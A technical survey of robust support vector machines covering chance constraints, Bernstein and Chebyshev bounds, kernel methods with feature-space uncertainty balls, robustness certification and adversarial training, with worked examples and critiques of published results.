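The table shows how much each method adds to the required margin in the example with 100 features. The Chebyshev column uses the means and standard deviations and assumes uncorrelated errors. The Bernstein columns assume independent errors.

| Failure probability ε | Box | Chebyshev | Bernstein, range and mean | Bernstein, range, mean and variance |
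|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 26.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 59.7 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 189.6 | 37.2 | 24.3 |

At ε = 0.05, the Bernstein bound that uses only the range and mean is only slightly less cautious than the Chebyshev bound, and at ε = 0.1 it is more cautious. It is much less cautious at small failure probabilities, because the Chebyshev multiplier grows like 1/√ε while the Bernstein multiplier grows only like the square root of log(1/ε).

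Even when they use the variance, Bernstein constraints in this cone form can be more cautious than Chebyshev constraints. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the Chebyshev constraint would add 4.4 at ε = 0.05, while the Bernstein constraint would add 8.1. The two are equal at a standard deviation of about 0.23. The cone form replaces the moment generating function with a bound of the form e^(ν²u²/2), and ν has to be more than three times σ to cover errors that are usually tiny but occasionally large. Nemirovski and Shapiro's original constraint uses the moment generating function itself. It would add 3.3 at a standard deviation of 0.1, and 15.2 instead of 16.0 at 0.6. That constraint is also convex, but it is not a second-order cone constraint.

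### The part of the ellipsoid inside the box

At ε = 0.05 and ν = 1, the ellipsoid extends 2.45 half-widths from its centre along each axis, which takes it outside the box. The true position can't be outside the box, so the classifier has to allow only for positions where the ellipsoid and the box overlap.

The worst case, which is the largest value of w·δ over the intersection of the box and the ellipsoid, can be computed by splitting the weight vector into two parts, w = u + v. The loss from u never exceeds its box penalty, Σ s_j|u_j|. The loss from v exceeds its ellipsoid penalty, κ√(Σ ν_j²s_j²v_j²), with probability at most ε. For any split, the total loss therefore exceeds the sum of the two penalties with probability at most ε. The split that minimizes this sum gives exactly the worst case. The solver can find this split during training if u and v are additional variables.

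With 100 equal weights, the intersection changes nothing, because the worst point of the ellipsoid has an error of only 0.245 in each feature, well inside the box. The intersection matters when a few features dominate. If one weight is 30 and the other 99 are 1, the box alone adds 129 to the required margin and the ellipsoid alone adds 77.4. Their intersection adds 52.2, because the box limits the loss from the large weight and the ellipsoid accounts for errors averaging out across the small ones.

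### How cautious the bound still is

A Bernstein bound has to hold for every distribution that fits the stated information, and it is loose even for the worst of them. In the example, the sum of 100 independent errors is close to Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6, so a margin of about 10 would be enough for ε = 0.05. The bound requires a margin of 16.0, which makes the true failure probability around half a percent or less.

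Nemirovski and Shapiro found a similar gap in a made-up investment problem. An investor divides one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets and wants the largest profit that can be guaranteed with probability 95%. The worst-case solution was to hold only cash and earn nothing. The Bernstein solution guaranteed a profit of 5.9%, and it fell short in 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, when 5% was allowed. They then raised the method's nominal failure probability as far as they could while keeping the true one, as estimated by simulation, within 5%. The best setting, 30%, raised the guaranteed profit to 6.9%, and the investor fell short in 4.3% of simulations. By their estimate, no portfolio could have guaranteed more than 8.0%.

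They also tried the constraint sampling method that Calafiore and Campi had analysed. With the 14,684 samples the theory required, the guaranteed profit was 5.6%. It rose to 6.7% when they used the same kind of tuning to cut the number of samples to 550. The Bernstein method did slightly better both times. It also takes no more work when ε is very small, whereas the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

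A classifier can be tuned in the same way, but tuning removes much of the difference between the two bounds. If the errors are uncorrelated and their standard deviation is the same fraction of the half-width in every feature, the Chebyshev and Bernstein ellipsoids have the same shape. Choosing their size by validation then gives the same classifier, as it does with the Gaussian and Chebyshev versions. The Bernstein bound has the greatest advantage when the user must fix ε in advance or also uses the limits of the box.

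### Test results, wider margins and estimated moments

Ben-Tal and colleagues tested their classifiers on artificial and real data and reported that the classifiers handled uncertain data better than existing methods, outperforming them in many cases. They also discussed how to classify new points whose measurements are uncertain and how to measure a classifier's error on such points.

Both Bhadra and colleagues and Ben-Tal and colleagues argued that their classifiers should generalize better because they have wider margins. This is weak as a general argument, because any method with smaller uncertainty sets has easier constraints, so its margin on separable data will be at least as wide. By that reasoning, the best choice would be the ordinary SVM, which has no uncertainty sets. A wider margin shows that protecting against errors narrowed the margin less, but only test data can show whether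 the classifier is still protected enough.

The moments are usually estimates, so the classifiers also have to tolerate errors in them. Bhadra (2015), in *Learning Robust Support Vector Machine Classifiers With Uncertain Observations*, used bounds on the second moments instead of exact values, and reported that this made the classifiers robust to estimation errors. The guarantee still holds if the true variance is below the bound, so overestimating the variance only reduces the margin.

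Errors in the means increase the required margin more. Nemirovski and Shapiro's method also covers means that are known only to lie in an interval. If each mean may be off by up to e_j, the constraint needs an extra term Σ e_j|w_j|, which is equivalent to letting the centre of the ellipsoid lie anywhere in a small box. Suppose each mean in the example comes from 36 repeated measurements, so that its standard error is 0.1. Allowing for one standard error in every feature raises the required margin by 10, from 24.5 to 34.5 at ε = 0.05. Like the original box around the measurements, the small box guards against all the errors taking their worst values at once. If the estimation errors are independent, their combined effect on the score is typically only about 1.

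### What the proof needs from the data

The proof by Bhadra and colleagues needs the errors in different features to be independent, although they wrote that their method assumes nothing about the uncertainty beyond its range and mean. Almost all of the improvement depends on independence. Without it, all 100 errors in the example could be +1 together or −1 together, each with probability one half. The ranges are unchanged and every mean is still 0, but the score falls by 100 half the time, so the required margin is again as large as the box's.

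Uncorrelated errors are not enough either. Suppose 50 randomly chosen features move up by 0.597 and the other 50 move down by the same amount. All 100 then shift together, by 0.262 in the harmful direction with probability 5% and by 0.014 in the other direction otherwise. Every error stays inside the box, has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, and is uncorrelated with every other. Yet the score loses 26.2 with probability 5%, exactly the loss the Chebyshev constraint allows for. Knowing the limits therefore doesn't improve on Chebyshev here unless the errors are also independent. Without independence, a classifier with the Bernstein margin of 16.0 could fail with probability 12% instead of 5%.

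Correlation between the errors causes a bigger problem. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 6 to almost 20. A margin of 16.0 would then fail about 21% of the time, assuming the total is still roughly Gaussian. The Chebyshev constraint can account for this through the covariance matrix, but it then requires a much larger margin. The box needs no change.

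*A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties* calls independence a strong assumption and says it covers all the elements in the data set. The proof only requires the errors within each training point to be independent, because each chance constraint concerns a single point. Two patients can therefore be measured on the same badly calibrated machine if we know the mean and range of each patient's errors. Taking two measurements of the same patient on that machine would violate the assumption, because a calibration error would shift both.

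Real features often violate even this weaker condition. One widely used breast-cancer data set includes the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so an error in tracing the outline of a nucleus affects all three. In gene-expression data, a poorly prepared sample can distort the readings of thousands of genes at once. When the uncertainty comes from missing values in an image, the errors in neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated.

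Independence makes the method much easier to use. With 100 features, the method needs 100 means and 100 variances, while a full covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries. Ben-Tal and colleagues note in *Robust Optimization* that a distribution is relatively easy to identify when its components are independent, but that identifying a general distribution in many dimensions would take an unrealistic number of observations.

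Measurement error also makes the mean harder to specify. An instrument's error distribution describes how readings vary around a true value, but a chance constraint requires the distribution of the true value around a reading, which can be quite different. Suppose a feature is Gaussian within a class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the instrument adds independent Gaussian error with the same standard deviation. Among patients whose reading is 2 above the class mean, the true values are on average only 1 above it. An ellipsoid centred on the reading would therefore be in the wrong place, even though the instrument is unbiased.

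When errors have known common causes, one can keep the Bernstein bound by writing each error as a combination of independent factors and applying the proof to those factors. Nemirovski and Shapiro did this in the investment problem, where eight common factors affected all the returns and each asset also had its own independent noise. In the example with 100 features, suppose a calibration error of up to 0.2, with mean 0, shifts all the measurements together, on top of their separate errors of up to 1. This shift can change the score by up to 20. The required margin for range and mean at ε = 0.05 rises from 24.5 to 2.45 × √(100 + 20²), or about 55.

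*A MCMC/Bernstein approach to chance constrained programs* (Zhao and Kumar, 2014) extended the Bernstein approximation to dependent variables and to constraints that are not linear in them. When the variables are dependent, the mean of the exponential no longer splits into one factor per feature, and calculating it becomes the most computationally demanding part of the method.

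## Kernel classifiers and uncertainty in feature space, 2001 to 2026

The robust constraints so far all rely on the score w·x + b being linear in x. A displacement δ then changes the score by w·δ wherever the point is, and the worst case has a simple formula. When the classifier's boundary is curved, the score is not linear in x, and the change caused by δ depends on the point.

A kernel classifier maps each input x to a vector φ(x) in a feature space, usually one with many more dimensions, and separates the mapped points with a hyperplane there. Suppose x is a single number and φ(x) = (x, x²). The inputs then lie along a parabola, and a straight line that cuts the parabola twice separates a middle interval from the inputs on either side, which no single threshold on x can do. Training never needs φ itself, because a kernel function k(x, x′) supplies the dot product φ(x)·φ(x′). The weight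 vector is a combination of the mapped training points, w = Σ a_jφ(x_j), so the score is

f(x) = Σ a_j k(x_j, x) + b.

Training uses the inputs only through the kernel matrix K, or Gram matrix, which holds k(x_i, x_j) for every pair of training points.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)),

where h is the bandwidth. It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are one bandwidth apart, and almost 0 beyond three. The score is therefore a landscape of hills and pits centred on the training points.

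If a positive point can lie anywhere in a ball, its worst position is where the score is lowest. The score may have several local minima in the ball, and no general formula finds the lowest. In feature space the score is linear again, but the ball becomes a curved set, just as an interval of x-values becomes an arc of the parabola. Replacing this set with its convex hull would leave the minimum score unchanged, but the hull rarely has a usable description.

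### Uncertain moments, kernel values and kernel matrices

The minimax probability machine extends to kernels most easily, because it needs only the mean and variance of the score within each class. Lanckriet and colleagues noted that any part of w orthogonal to all the mapped training points changes neither quantity, so w can be a combination of those points, with coefficients a. Apart from the offset, the training scores are then the entries of Ka, where K is the kernel matrix, and their mean and variance in each class are easy to compute. The result is again a second-order cone program, with one unknown per training point instead of one per feature.

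However, the guarantee can be meaningless when the classifier has as many coefficients as training points. The kernel matrix of a Gaussian kernel is invertible when all the points are distinct, so some choice of a gives every positive training point a score of 1 and every negative one a score of 0. The estimated variance within each class is then zero, and so is the guaranteed error, even if the labels are random. Lanckriet and colleagues reported guarantees between 33.0% and 92.7% for the Gaussian kernel, so something must have kept their solver from reaching this solution, perhaps rounding or a little regularization. Adding a multiple of the identity to each covariance matrix, as in the 2002 correction for estimation errors, rules out this solution.

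Shivaswamy and colleagues had more trouble with their ellipsoids around single points. The dual of their linear problem contains dot products between the worst-case points of different ellipsoids. Those points are unknown until the solver finds them, so there is nothing to put into the kernel function. They therefore treated the vector of kernel values q_i = (k(x_1, x_i), …, k(x_n, x_i)) as the uncertain quantity. The score a·q_i + b is linear in q_i, and the Chebyshev constraint becomes

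y_i(a·q_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i + κ‖S_i^(1/2)a‖,

where S_i is the covariance matrix of the kernel values.

Their formula for missing data gives the covariance of the inputs, not of the kernel values. For S_i they suggested either a sphere or an estimate from the kernel vectors of the nearest neighbours. The neighbour estimate reflects how much the data vary around a point, not how accurately the point was measured. Two examples with the same neighbours would get the same S_i, even if one had a single missing value and the other was missing half its values.

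The mean is also slightly wrong, because Shivaswamy and colleagues used the kernel values at the filled-in point. Suppose a single input has a Gaussian error with standard deviation h and its filled-in value coincides with a training point. The kernel value there is 1, but its mean over the input's possible positions is 0.71. For Gaussian errors and a Gaussian kernel, the mean and covariance both have exact formulas, so neither approximation was necessary in that case.

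They tested the kernel version on artificial data in five dimensions, with one class in a ball of radius 1 and the other in a surrounding shell between radii 2 and 3. They deleted some of the training values and filled the gaps by linear regression. The linear classifiers failed, as they must on such data, and the robust kernel classifier had the lowest error. Both classes are symmetric about the origin, so regression fills each gap with a value near zero and moves points of the shell towards the ball. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the classifier can discount filled-in values, but each of the ten test sets had only 20 points.

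Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Methods for Robust Classification Under Uncertainty in Kernel Matrices*, put the uncertainty in the kernel matrix. They wrote it as a combination of given kernel matrices, K = K_0 + Σ u_l K_l, where the coefficients u_l lie in a norm-bounded set. For fixed a, the training scores are linear in K and therefore in the coefficients, so the worst case over a ball of coefficients is again a dual norm. Training becomes a second-order cone program. Interior-point methods are too slow for this program on large data sets, so Ben-Tal and colleagues developed a faster algorithm whose error shrinks as the inverse square of the number of iterations.

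This approach suits objects that have no natural list of measurements. Ben-Tal and colleagues tested it on protein structures and artificial data, and reported that it achieved the desired robustness. However, the matrices K_l are hard to choose. Maggioni and Spinelli (2023), in *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, object that the form of these matrices is typically unknown, so it is unclear how to describe the uncertainty set without sampling. Someone who knows that each input may be off by 0.1 still has to translate that error into kernel matrices.

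### A ball around the mapped point

Maggioni and Spinelli start from the input error and enclose the curved set in a ball. The distance between two mapped points depends only on kernel values:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² = k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x + δ, x).

For the Gaussian kernel the first two terms are 1. If δ has length at most r, the mapped point therefore stays within

R = √(2 − 2exp(−r²/(2h²)))

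of φ(x). An input radius of half the bandwidth gives R = 0.485. For boxes, Maggioni and Spinelli first enclose the box in a Euclidean ball, which multiplies r by the square root of the number of features. Polynomial kernels give different radii to different points. With k(x, x′) = (x·x′)², the bound is R = 2‖x‖r + r², so for r = 0.1 it is 0.21 at a distance of 1 from the origin and 0.61 at a distance of 3.

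If the whole feature-space ball lies on the correct side of a hyperplane, the hyperplane classifies every input in the original ball correctly. The required margin rises by R‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(aᵀKa).

This is safe but conservative, because most of the ball corresponds to no input. With a Gaussian kernel, every mapped point has length 1, so the mapped points all lie on the surface of a sphere, while the ball extends inside and outside it. Even on that surface, inputs with n features fill only an n-dimensional sheet in a space with infinitely many dimensions.

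In the simplest classifier, the score is a single hill of height 1. Moving a point half a bandwidth from the top of the hill lowers its score by 0.118. The feature-space ball allows for a loss of 0.485, about four times as much, because the ball includes moving φ(x) straight towards the origin, which no change to the input can do.

The same geometry limits the method for any data. Two points mapped by a Gaussian kernel are always less than √2 apart, so balls around points of opposite classes overlap once their radius R reaches 0.707. No classifier can then separate them, so the method cannot protect against an input radius of more than about 0.76 bandwidths. Below that limit, input balls of equal radius give feature-space balls of equal radius, which leave a hard-margin SVM unchanged, as in the linear case.

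Maggioni and Spinelli's own constraint is more cautious still. Their theorem states that requiring the margin throughout the input ball is equivalent to

y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i + R_i Σ_j √k(x_j, x_j) |a_j|.

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each training point separately, adds up the bounds, and treats the total as attainable even when no displacement attains it. So the constraint is sufficient for protection but not, in general, necessary. The sum is never smaller than ‖w‖ and can be much larger. However, the constraint becomes linear once an extra variable replaces each |a_j|, so training with a 1-norm objective is a linear program.

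An extreme example, with 100 training points per class and every two points at least ten bandwidths apart, shows how much the two steps can lose. The kernel matrix is almost the identity, and the hard-margin SVM has coefficients of 1 and −1 and an offset of 0. If a positive point moves by four bandwidths, the Gaussian centered at its original position still contributes 0.0003 to the score, while all the others together contribute at most 0.000003 in absolute value, so the classifier remains correct.

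| How one bounds the loss | Input radius guaranteed, in bandwidths |
|---|---|
| Each hill and pit separately | at least 4 |
| Feature-space ball, R‖w‖ | 0.07 |
| Maggioni and Spinelli's sum | 0.005 |

### A theorem and its counterexample

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, had already studied how robustness in feature space relates to robustness in the inputs. They proved that the ordinary kernel SVM is itself robust in feature space to disturbances whose total size across the training points is limited. They also showed that this protection carries over to the inputs if the kernel is smooth enough that small input changes cause small changes in φ(x). For a case where it does not carry over, they gave the example of a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, any change to an input moves φ(x)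 by √2, and the SVM gives the same answer for every point outside the training set.

In an appendix they went further. For kernels that decrease with distance, such as the Gaussian, they stated that the two worst cases are exactly equal:

largest w·φ(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ r = w·φ(x) + R‖w‖, for every x and w.

In *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) disproved this by choosing w = φ(x). No input gives a score above 1, so the left-hand side is 1. The right-hand side is 1 + R, because the ball includes points farther from the origin than any mapped input. When r is half the bandwidth, the right-hand side is 1.485.

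In the second half of the proof, Xu and colleagues wrongly assumed that mapped inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space. Mapped inputs all lie on the sphere, and only their weighted sums come arbitrarily close to every point.

The first half of the proof correctly shows that the left-hand side is never larger than the right, which makes the feature-space ball safe. The two sides are also equal for some classifiers. If δ has length r and w = φ(x + δ) − φ(x), then w has length R, and moving the input by δ raises the score by exactly R‖w‖. R is therefore the smallest radius that is safe for every possible w, and a less cautious method has to use information about the particular classifier. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi themselves pointed out that nothing else in the paper depended on the false half.

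### Test results with feature-space balls

Maggioni and Spinelli tested their method on 12 public data sets, averaging the error over 96 random splits with 75% of the data for training. Their classifier adds a step after training that shifts the boundary to reduce the number of training errors. They tried three shapes of input set, and on each data set at least one had a lower error than the version without protection. The table gives some of the results for the best shape on each data set, alongside those for the SVM from the scikit-learn library with its own best kernel.

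| Data set | Kernel | Error without protection | Error with protection | Standard SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Gaussian | 20.47% | 19.12% | 19.48% |
| Biodegradation | Gaussian | 12.88% | 11.78% | 12.57% |
| Breast cancer diagnostic | Quadratic | 3.02% | 2.39% | 2.78% |
| Dermatology | Quadratic | 1.64% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| Parkinson | Linear | 13.19% | 12.37% | 9.41% |

The protected classifier beat the standard SVM on eight of the ten data sets where Maggioni and Spinelli compared the two. But the comparison favors the protected classifier, because they chose the kernel and the scaling of the data by test error and describe no validation step for choosing among seven sizes of input set. A linear kernel was the best choice on five of the 12 data sets, so those results provide no evidence about curved boundaries.

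The gains may also have little to do with data errors. With a Gaussian kernel, as with equal boxes, the robust term mostly adds to a penalty already in the objective, here on Σ|a_j|. Maggioni and Spinelli chose the strength of that penalty by the lowest training error, which tends to favour too little regularization, so the robust term could have helped by adding more.

On the breast cancer data, the classifier labelled every malignant tumour benign once the input radius exceeded a thousandth of the largest standard deviation of any feature. Real measurement errors could easily be larger than that. Maggioni and Spinelli recommend small radii for such data, but a radius chosen to avoid this misclassification no longer describes the accuracy of the measurements.

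### Certifying a trained classifier

One can also train an SVM in the usual way and then check whether a given input is safe. This is easier than robust training because the coefficients a_j are fixed and only the input varies. The check requires a lower bound on y·f over the input set. If the bound is positive, no perturbation in the set can change the prediction.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes a tool, SAVer, that computes such bounds. In its simplest form, the tool replaces each feature with an interval and evaluates the formula for the score using interval arithmetic. For a Gaussian kernel and a box, this gives the exact range of each kernel value. Adding these ranges makes the bound less accurate, because different terms may reach their worst values at different inputs. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts 2x − x between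 −3 and 3, although it equals x and therefore stays between −1 and 1.

To reduce this loss, *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* combines intervals with a second representation that tracks how each quantity depends on the original features. In the example, this would identify both terms as multiples of the same x and give the correct range. The check is sound, so a positive answer proves robustness, but a negative answer may only mean that the bound was too loose. Computation grows with the number of support vectors, which can reach tens of thousands.

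*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) uses Lagrangian duality to bound the lowest score from below for linear, polynomial, sigmoid and Gaussian kernels. Every feasible choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, so the calculation can certify an input even before it finishes.

Unlike the feature-space radius R, both methods depend on the classifier's coefficients. In the example with 200 distant points, adding up the separate ranges of the hills and pits is enough to certify a radius of four bandwidths.

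### Adversarial training of kernel models

Recent work has returned to robust training, now with an opponent in mind who chooses the worst perturbation of each training point. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, place the perturbation in feature space. They study regression, where the model predicts a number y and pays the squared error. With a feature-space ball of radius R, the worst loss at a training point is

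(|y − f(x)| + R‖w‖)².

They minimize the average of this loss by solving a series of reweighted kernel ridge regressions, an established method that penalizes ‖w‖². They prove that the feature-space loss is at least as large as the loss from the corresponding input perturbations. The proof again uses only the direction of the inequality that gives an upper bound.

On the Abalone data set, they measured R², here the share of the variance that the model explains. The attacks changed the inputs by up to 0.1 in Euclidean length or by up to 0.1 in each feature.

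| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack | Attack on every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

The small feature-space radius barely reduces performance without an attack and improves it considerably under both attacks. The larger radius lowers the explained variance by a third but protects better against the stronger attack. Surprisingly, training on input perturbations barely improves on ordinary ridge regression, even against the type of attack it was meant for. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. If so, the comparison shows that their method is more practical, but a better optimizer for the input-space problem might reverse the result.

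Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, say that feature-space bounds are often too conservative and that adversarial training on the inputs themselves is an open problem. Their approximation treats f as linear near each training point, so a small displacement of length r changes the score by at most r times the dual norm of the gradient of f. This gradient plays the role of w in a linear classifier. For two classes and a suitable loss function, adding this penalty gives a convex problem whose solution contains both kernel values and derivatives of the kernel at the training points.

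The gradient penalty can overestimate or underestimate the loss. For the classifier with a single hill and a displacement of half a bandwidth, it gives a loss of 0.303 for a point one bandwidth from the centre, close to the true 0.282. At the top of the hill the gradient is zero, so the penalty is also zero, although the true loss is 0.118. The method therefore offers no guarantee for perturbations of a fixed size, and Yadav and colleagues used attacks to measure its success. They found that it made kernel logistic regression, which replaces the SVM's hinge loss with a logistic one, more robust.

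Kernel models without adversarial training also did well. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, when every pixel could change by up to 40 of 255 brightness levels, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. But an SVM with the same type of kernel kept only 16.2%, so the kernel alone cannot explain the result. Kernel logistic regression was also less accurate than almost all the other models on unaltered images. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the kernel models had no clear advantage over a convolutional network.

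Yadav and colleagues also found that shorter bandwidths made the kernel models more robust. Feature-space bounds suggest the opposite because, for a given input radius, R grows as the bandwidth shrinks. Both can be true, as in the example with distant points, where the narrow hills leave every training point far from the boundary but the feature-space ball certifies almost none of that distance. The measured robustness could still be too high, since an attack can miss errors that exist. Yadav and colleagues repeated the tests with an attack that needs no gradients and found the original figures misleading only for one approximate type of kernel model. They acknowledge that the attacks were designed for neural networks and may overstate how robust kernel models are.

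## What the perturbations stood for, 2001 to 2013

Most of the methods so far find the displacement δ that lowers a point's score the most. The formula is the same whether δ comes from a badly calibrated instrument or from someone trying to fool the classifier. But an error in the training data happens before training, so it can't depend on the weight vector w, while someone trying to get a message past a spam filter can first learn how the filter works and then choose the most effective change.

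Work on robust SVMs up to 2011 dealt mostly with accidental errors in the data. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) designed SVMs to resist deliberate attacks. In 2013, researchers in Italy and Germany measured how well ordinary SVMs resist such an attack.

### Noise, missing values and biological variation

Shivaswamy and colleagues had in mind systematically censored observations, as well as missing values and slanted digits. Bi and Zhang started from a statistical model in which noise corrupts the inputs. In the sparse classifiers of 2004, the ellipsoids represented variation in gene-expression measurements. Biology was also part of the background to the interval methods. Bhadra and colleagues cited the 2003 report on interval data alongside a study of drug signatures in gene-activity data by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and others.

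The table compares what each method assumed.

| Method | Source of the set | One set for each | Budget | Data with the errors | Can the perturbation depend on w? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax probability machine, Lanckriet and colleagues | Class means and covariances | Class | Independent | Future data | Only its distribution |
| Interval data, El Ghaoui and colleagues | Standard error of each measurement | Point | Independent | Training | Yes |
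| Bounded errors, Trafalis and Alwazzi | Assumed bound | Point | Independent | Training | Yes |
| Sparse hyperplanes for gene expression | Rules of thumb applied to the data | Point | Independent | Training | Yes |
| Optimistic SVM, Bi and Zhang | Assumed noise level | Point | Independent | Training | Yes, in the classifier's favour |
| Missing values, Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Imputation, Gaussian errors | Point | Independent | Training | No |
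| Missing values, Shivaswamy and colleagues | Imputation, any distribution | Point | Independent | Training | Only its distribution |
| Bernstein constraints, Ben-Tal and colleagues | Range and moments of each measurement | Point | Independent | Training | Only its distribution |
| Regularization as robustness, Xu and colleagues | Limit on the total error | Training set | Shared | Training or test | Yes |
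| Adversarial SVM, Zhou and colleagues | Model of an attacker | Malicious point | Independent | Test | Yes |

"Only its distribution" means that the worst distribution may depend on w, but each error is still drawn at random from it. This protects much less against an opponent than a "yes" does, because an opponent who could choose the error itself could violate the margin constraint every time.

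Methods marked "yes" in the last column were not necessarily designed with an opponent in mind. The interval model is marked "yes" simply because a box includes its worst corner. Other assumptions would make little sense against an opponent. The Bernstein bound requires the errors in different features to be independent, but an opponent would coordinate them. Bi and Zhang's classifier assumes that every error is as harmless as possible. The experiments on missing data deleted values at random, although an opponent would hide the most revealing ones. Even *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties* sorts the models by the mathematical form of the uncertainty, such as norm-bounded noise, intervals or polyhedra, rather than by its cause.

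Spam researchers were already studying adversaries. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Dalvi and others from 2004 that treats spam filtering as a game between a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word separately, and a spammer who knows all its parameters. They also describe a 2006 SVM by Globerson and Roweis that minimizes the worst-case hinge loss when up to K features may be missing at test time. Features could be missing because a sensor broke or because a spammer removed the most incriminating words. The classifier guards against both by not giving any single feature too much weight.

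### Independent and shared budgets

Xu and colleagues gave four reasons for preparing for the worst case: an opponent may alter the data, as spam senders do when they change their messages to avoid detection; small changes to an image should not affect its label; the training and test data may be collected differently; and the worst-case approach is mathematically linked to chance constraints.

Their main result is about how the errors of different points combine. In the earlier models, every point can be in its worst position at the same time. Xu and colleagues call such sets "box-type", even when the set around each point is a sphere or an ellipsoid. They instead let the lengths of all the displacements add up to at most c and minimized the worst total hinge loss, without any penalty on w. If no hyperplane separates the training data, this worst total is exactly

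c‖w‖_* + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)),

where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of w.

The reason is that a displacement δ_i lowers the score of its point by at most ‖δ_i‖‖w‖_*. The point's slack rises by no more than this, so the total increase is at most c‖w‖_*. Since the data are not separable, at least one point is not on the correct side of the hyperplane. That point already needs slack, so any drop in its score increases the total loss by the same amount, and an opponent can reach the limit by using the whole budget on it.

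The formula is the objective of an ordinary regularized SVM. If c limits Euclidean lengths, it gives the soft-margin SVM with ‖w‖ in place of ½‖w‖², which only changes the scale of the constant. If c limits lengths in the max norm, it gives the 1-norm SVM. Comparing the optimality conditions shows that a soft-margin SVM with constant C corresponds to c = ‖w‖/C. For example, with C = 1, ‖w‖ = 2 and 500 training points, the lengths of the errors may total 2. They then average only 0.004 per point, while the edge of the strip is 0.5 from the boundary.

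An example with two points on a line shows how much the budget matters. The positive point is at 1 and the negative point is at −1, so b = 0 by symmetry. In one case the two displacements share a budget of 1.5, and in the other each point has its own budget of 1.5.

| Weight w | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss without errors | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst total, shared budget | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
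| Worst total, separate budgets | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Xu and colleagues' formula | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

With separate budgets, the two points can trade places, so no positive weight is safe and training returns w = 0. With a shared budget, only one point can cross the midpoint, and training returns w = 1, the same as the ordinary SVM. The two points are separable, and at w = 2 both are well outside the strip, so moving one to the strip's edge uses part of the budget. The formula is therefore too high at w = 2, but the best weight is still the same.

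For N points, the smallest independent sets that contain the shared set give each point the whole budget c. The penalty can then reach Nc‖w‖_*, which Xu and colleagues call overly conservative. They also use their theorem to explain why, as Trafalis and Gilbert observed in 2007, an ordinary regularized classifier often does better than a box-type robust one when the errors are neutral noise.

This comparison is fair only if the total error is limited to c. When every measurement is noisy, the total grows with N. Xu and colleagues suggest setting c so that the total stays below it with a chosen probability, or to the total's expected value if its distribution is known. If all the spread within the Twonorm classes is measurement error, with a typical length of 4.5, c must be about 4.5N. Training returns w = 0 once c reaches 2N, so the shared budget does not help here. A shared budget helps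 when a few points have large errors and the rest are nearly exact.

Xu and colleagues also interpreted the perturbation as the difference between the training data and the test data. Their proof pairs each test point with a training point that has the same label and is at most a distance c away. As both sets grow, the share of unpaired test points goes to zero, and for the paired points the penalty c‖w‖ bounds the average increase in loss. The regularized SVM therefore generalizes well because it tolerates small displacements, and the proof needs no measure of the classifier's complexity.

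This is less convincing as an explanation of results on real data. The proof divides the space into cells small enough that any two points in a cell are within c of each other, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing unless there are more than 10²⁰ training points.

### An opponent who moves only the malicious points

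Zhou and colleagues assumed that an opponent can change malicious examples, such as spam, but not legitimate ones. Large changes also make an example less useful to the opponent, because a spammer gains nothing from a message that no longer advertises anything. They proposed two models of what the opponent can do.

In the free-range model, the opponent only needs to know the smallest and largest valid value of each feature, min_j and max_j. The change to feature j of malicious point i satisfies

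C_f(min_j − x_ij) ≤ δ_ij ≤ C_f(max_j − x_ij),

where C_f is between 0 and 1. At C_f = 0 nothing moves, and at C_f = 1 the point can go anywhere in the valid range. The set is a box again, but the point is usually off-centre.

The restrained model gives each malicious point a target t_i among the legitimate data, for which Zhou and colleagues used the average legitimate example. Each feature may move only towards its target, and by at most the fraction

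C_ξ(1 − C_δ|t_ij − x_ij|/(|x_ij| + |t_ij|))

of the distance to it. Both constants are between 0 and 1. A large C_ξ allows larger changes, while a large C_δ makes long moves harder. For a feature with value 2 and target 6, the ratio in the formula is 4/8. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the feature may cover 75% of the distance, which takes it up to 5. The malicious point is now at one corner of its box, and the opposite corner is as close to the target as the opponent can get.

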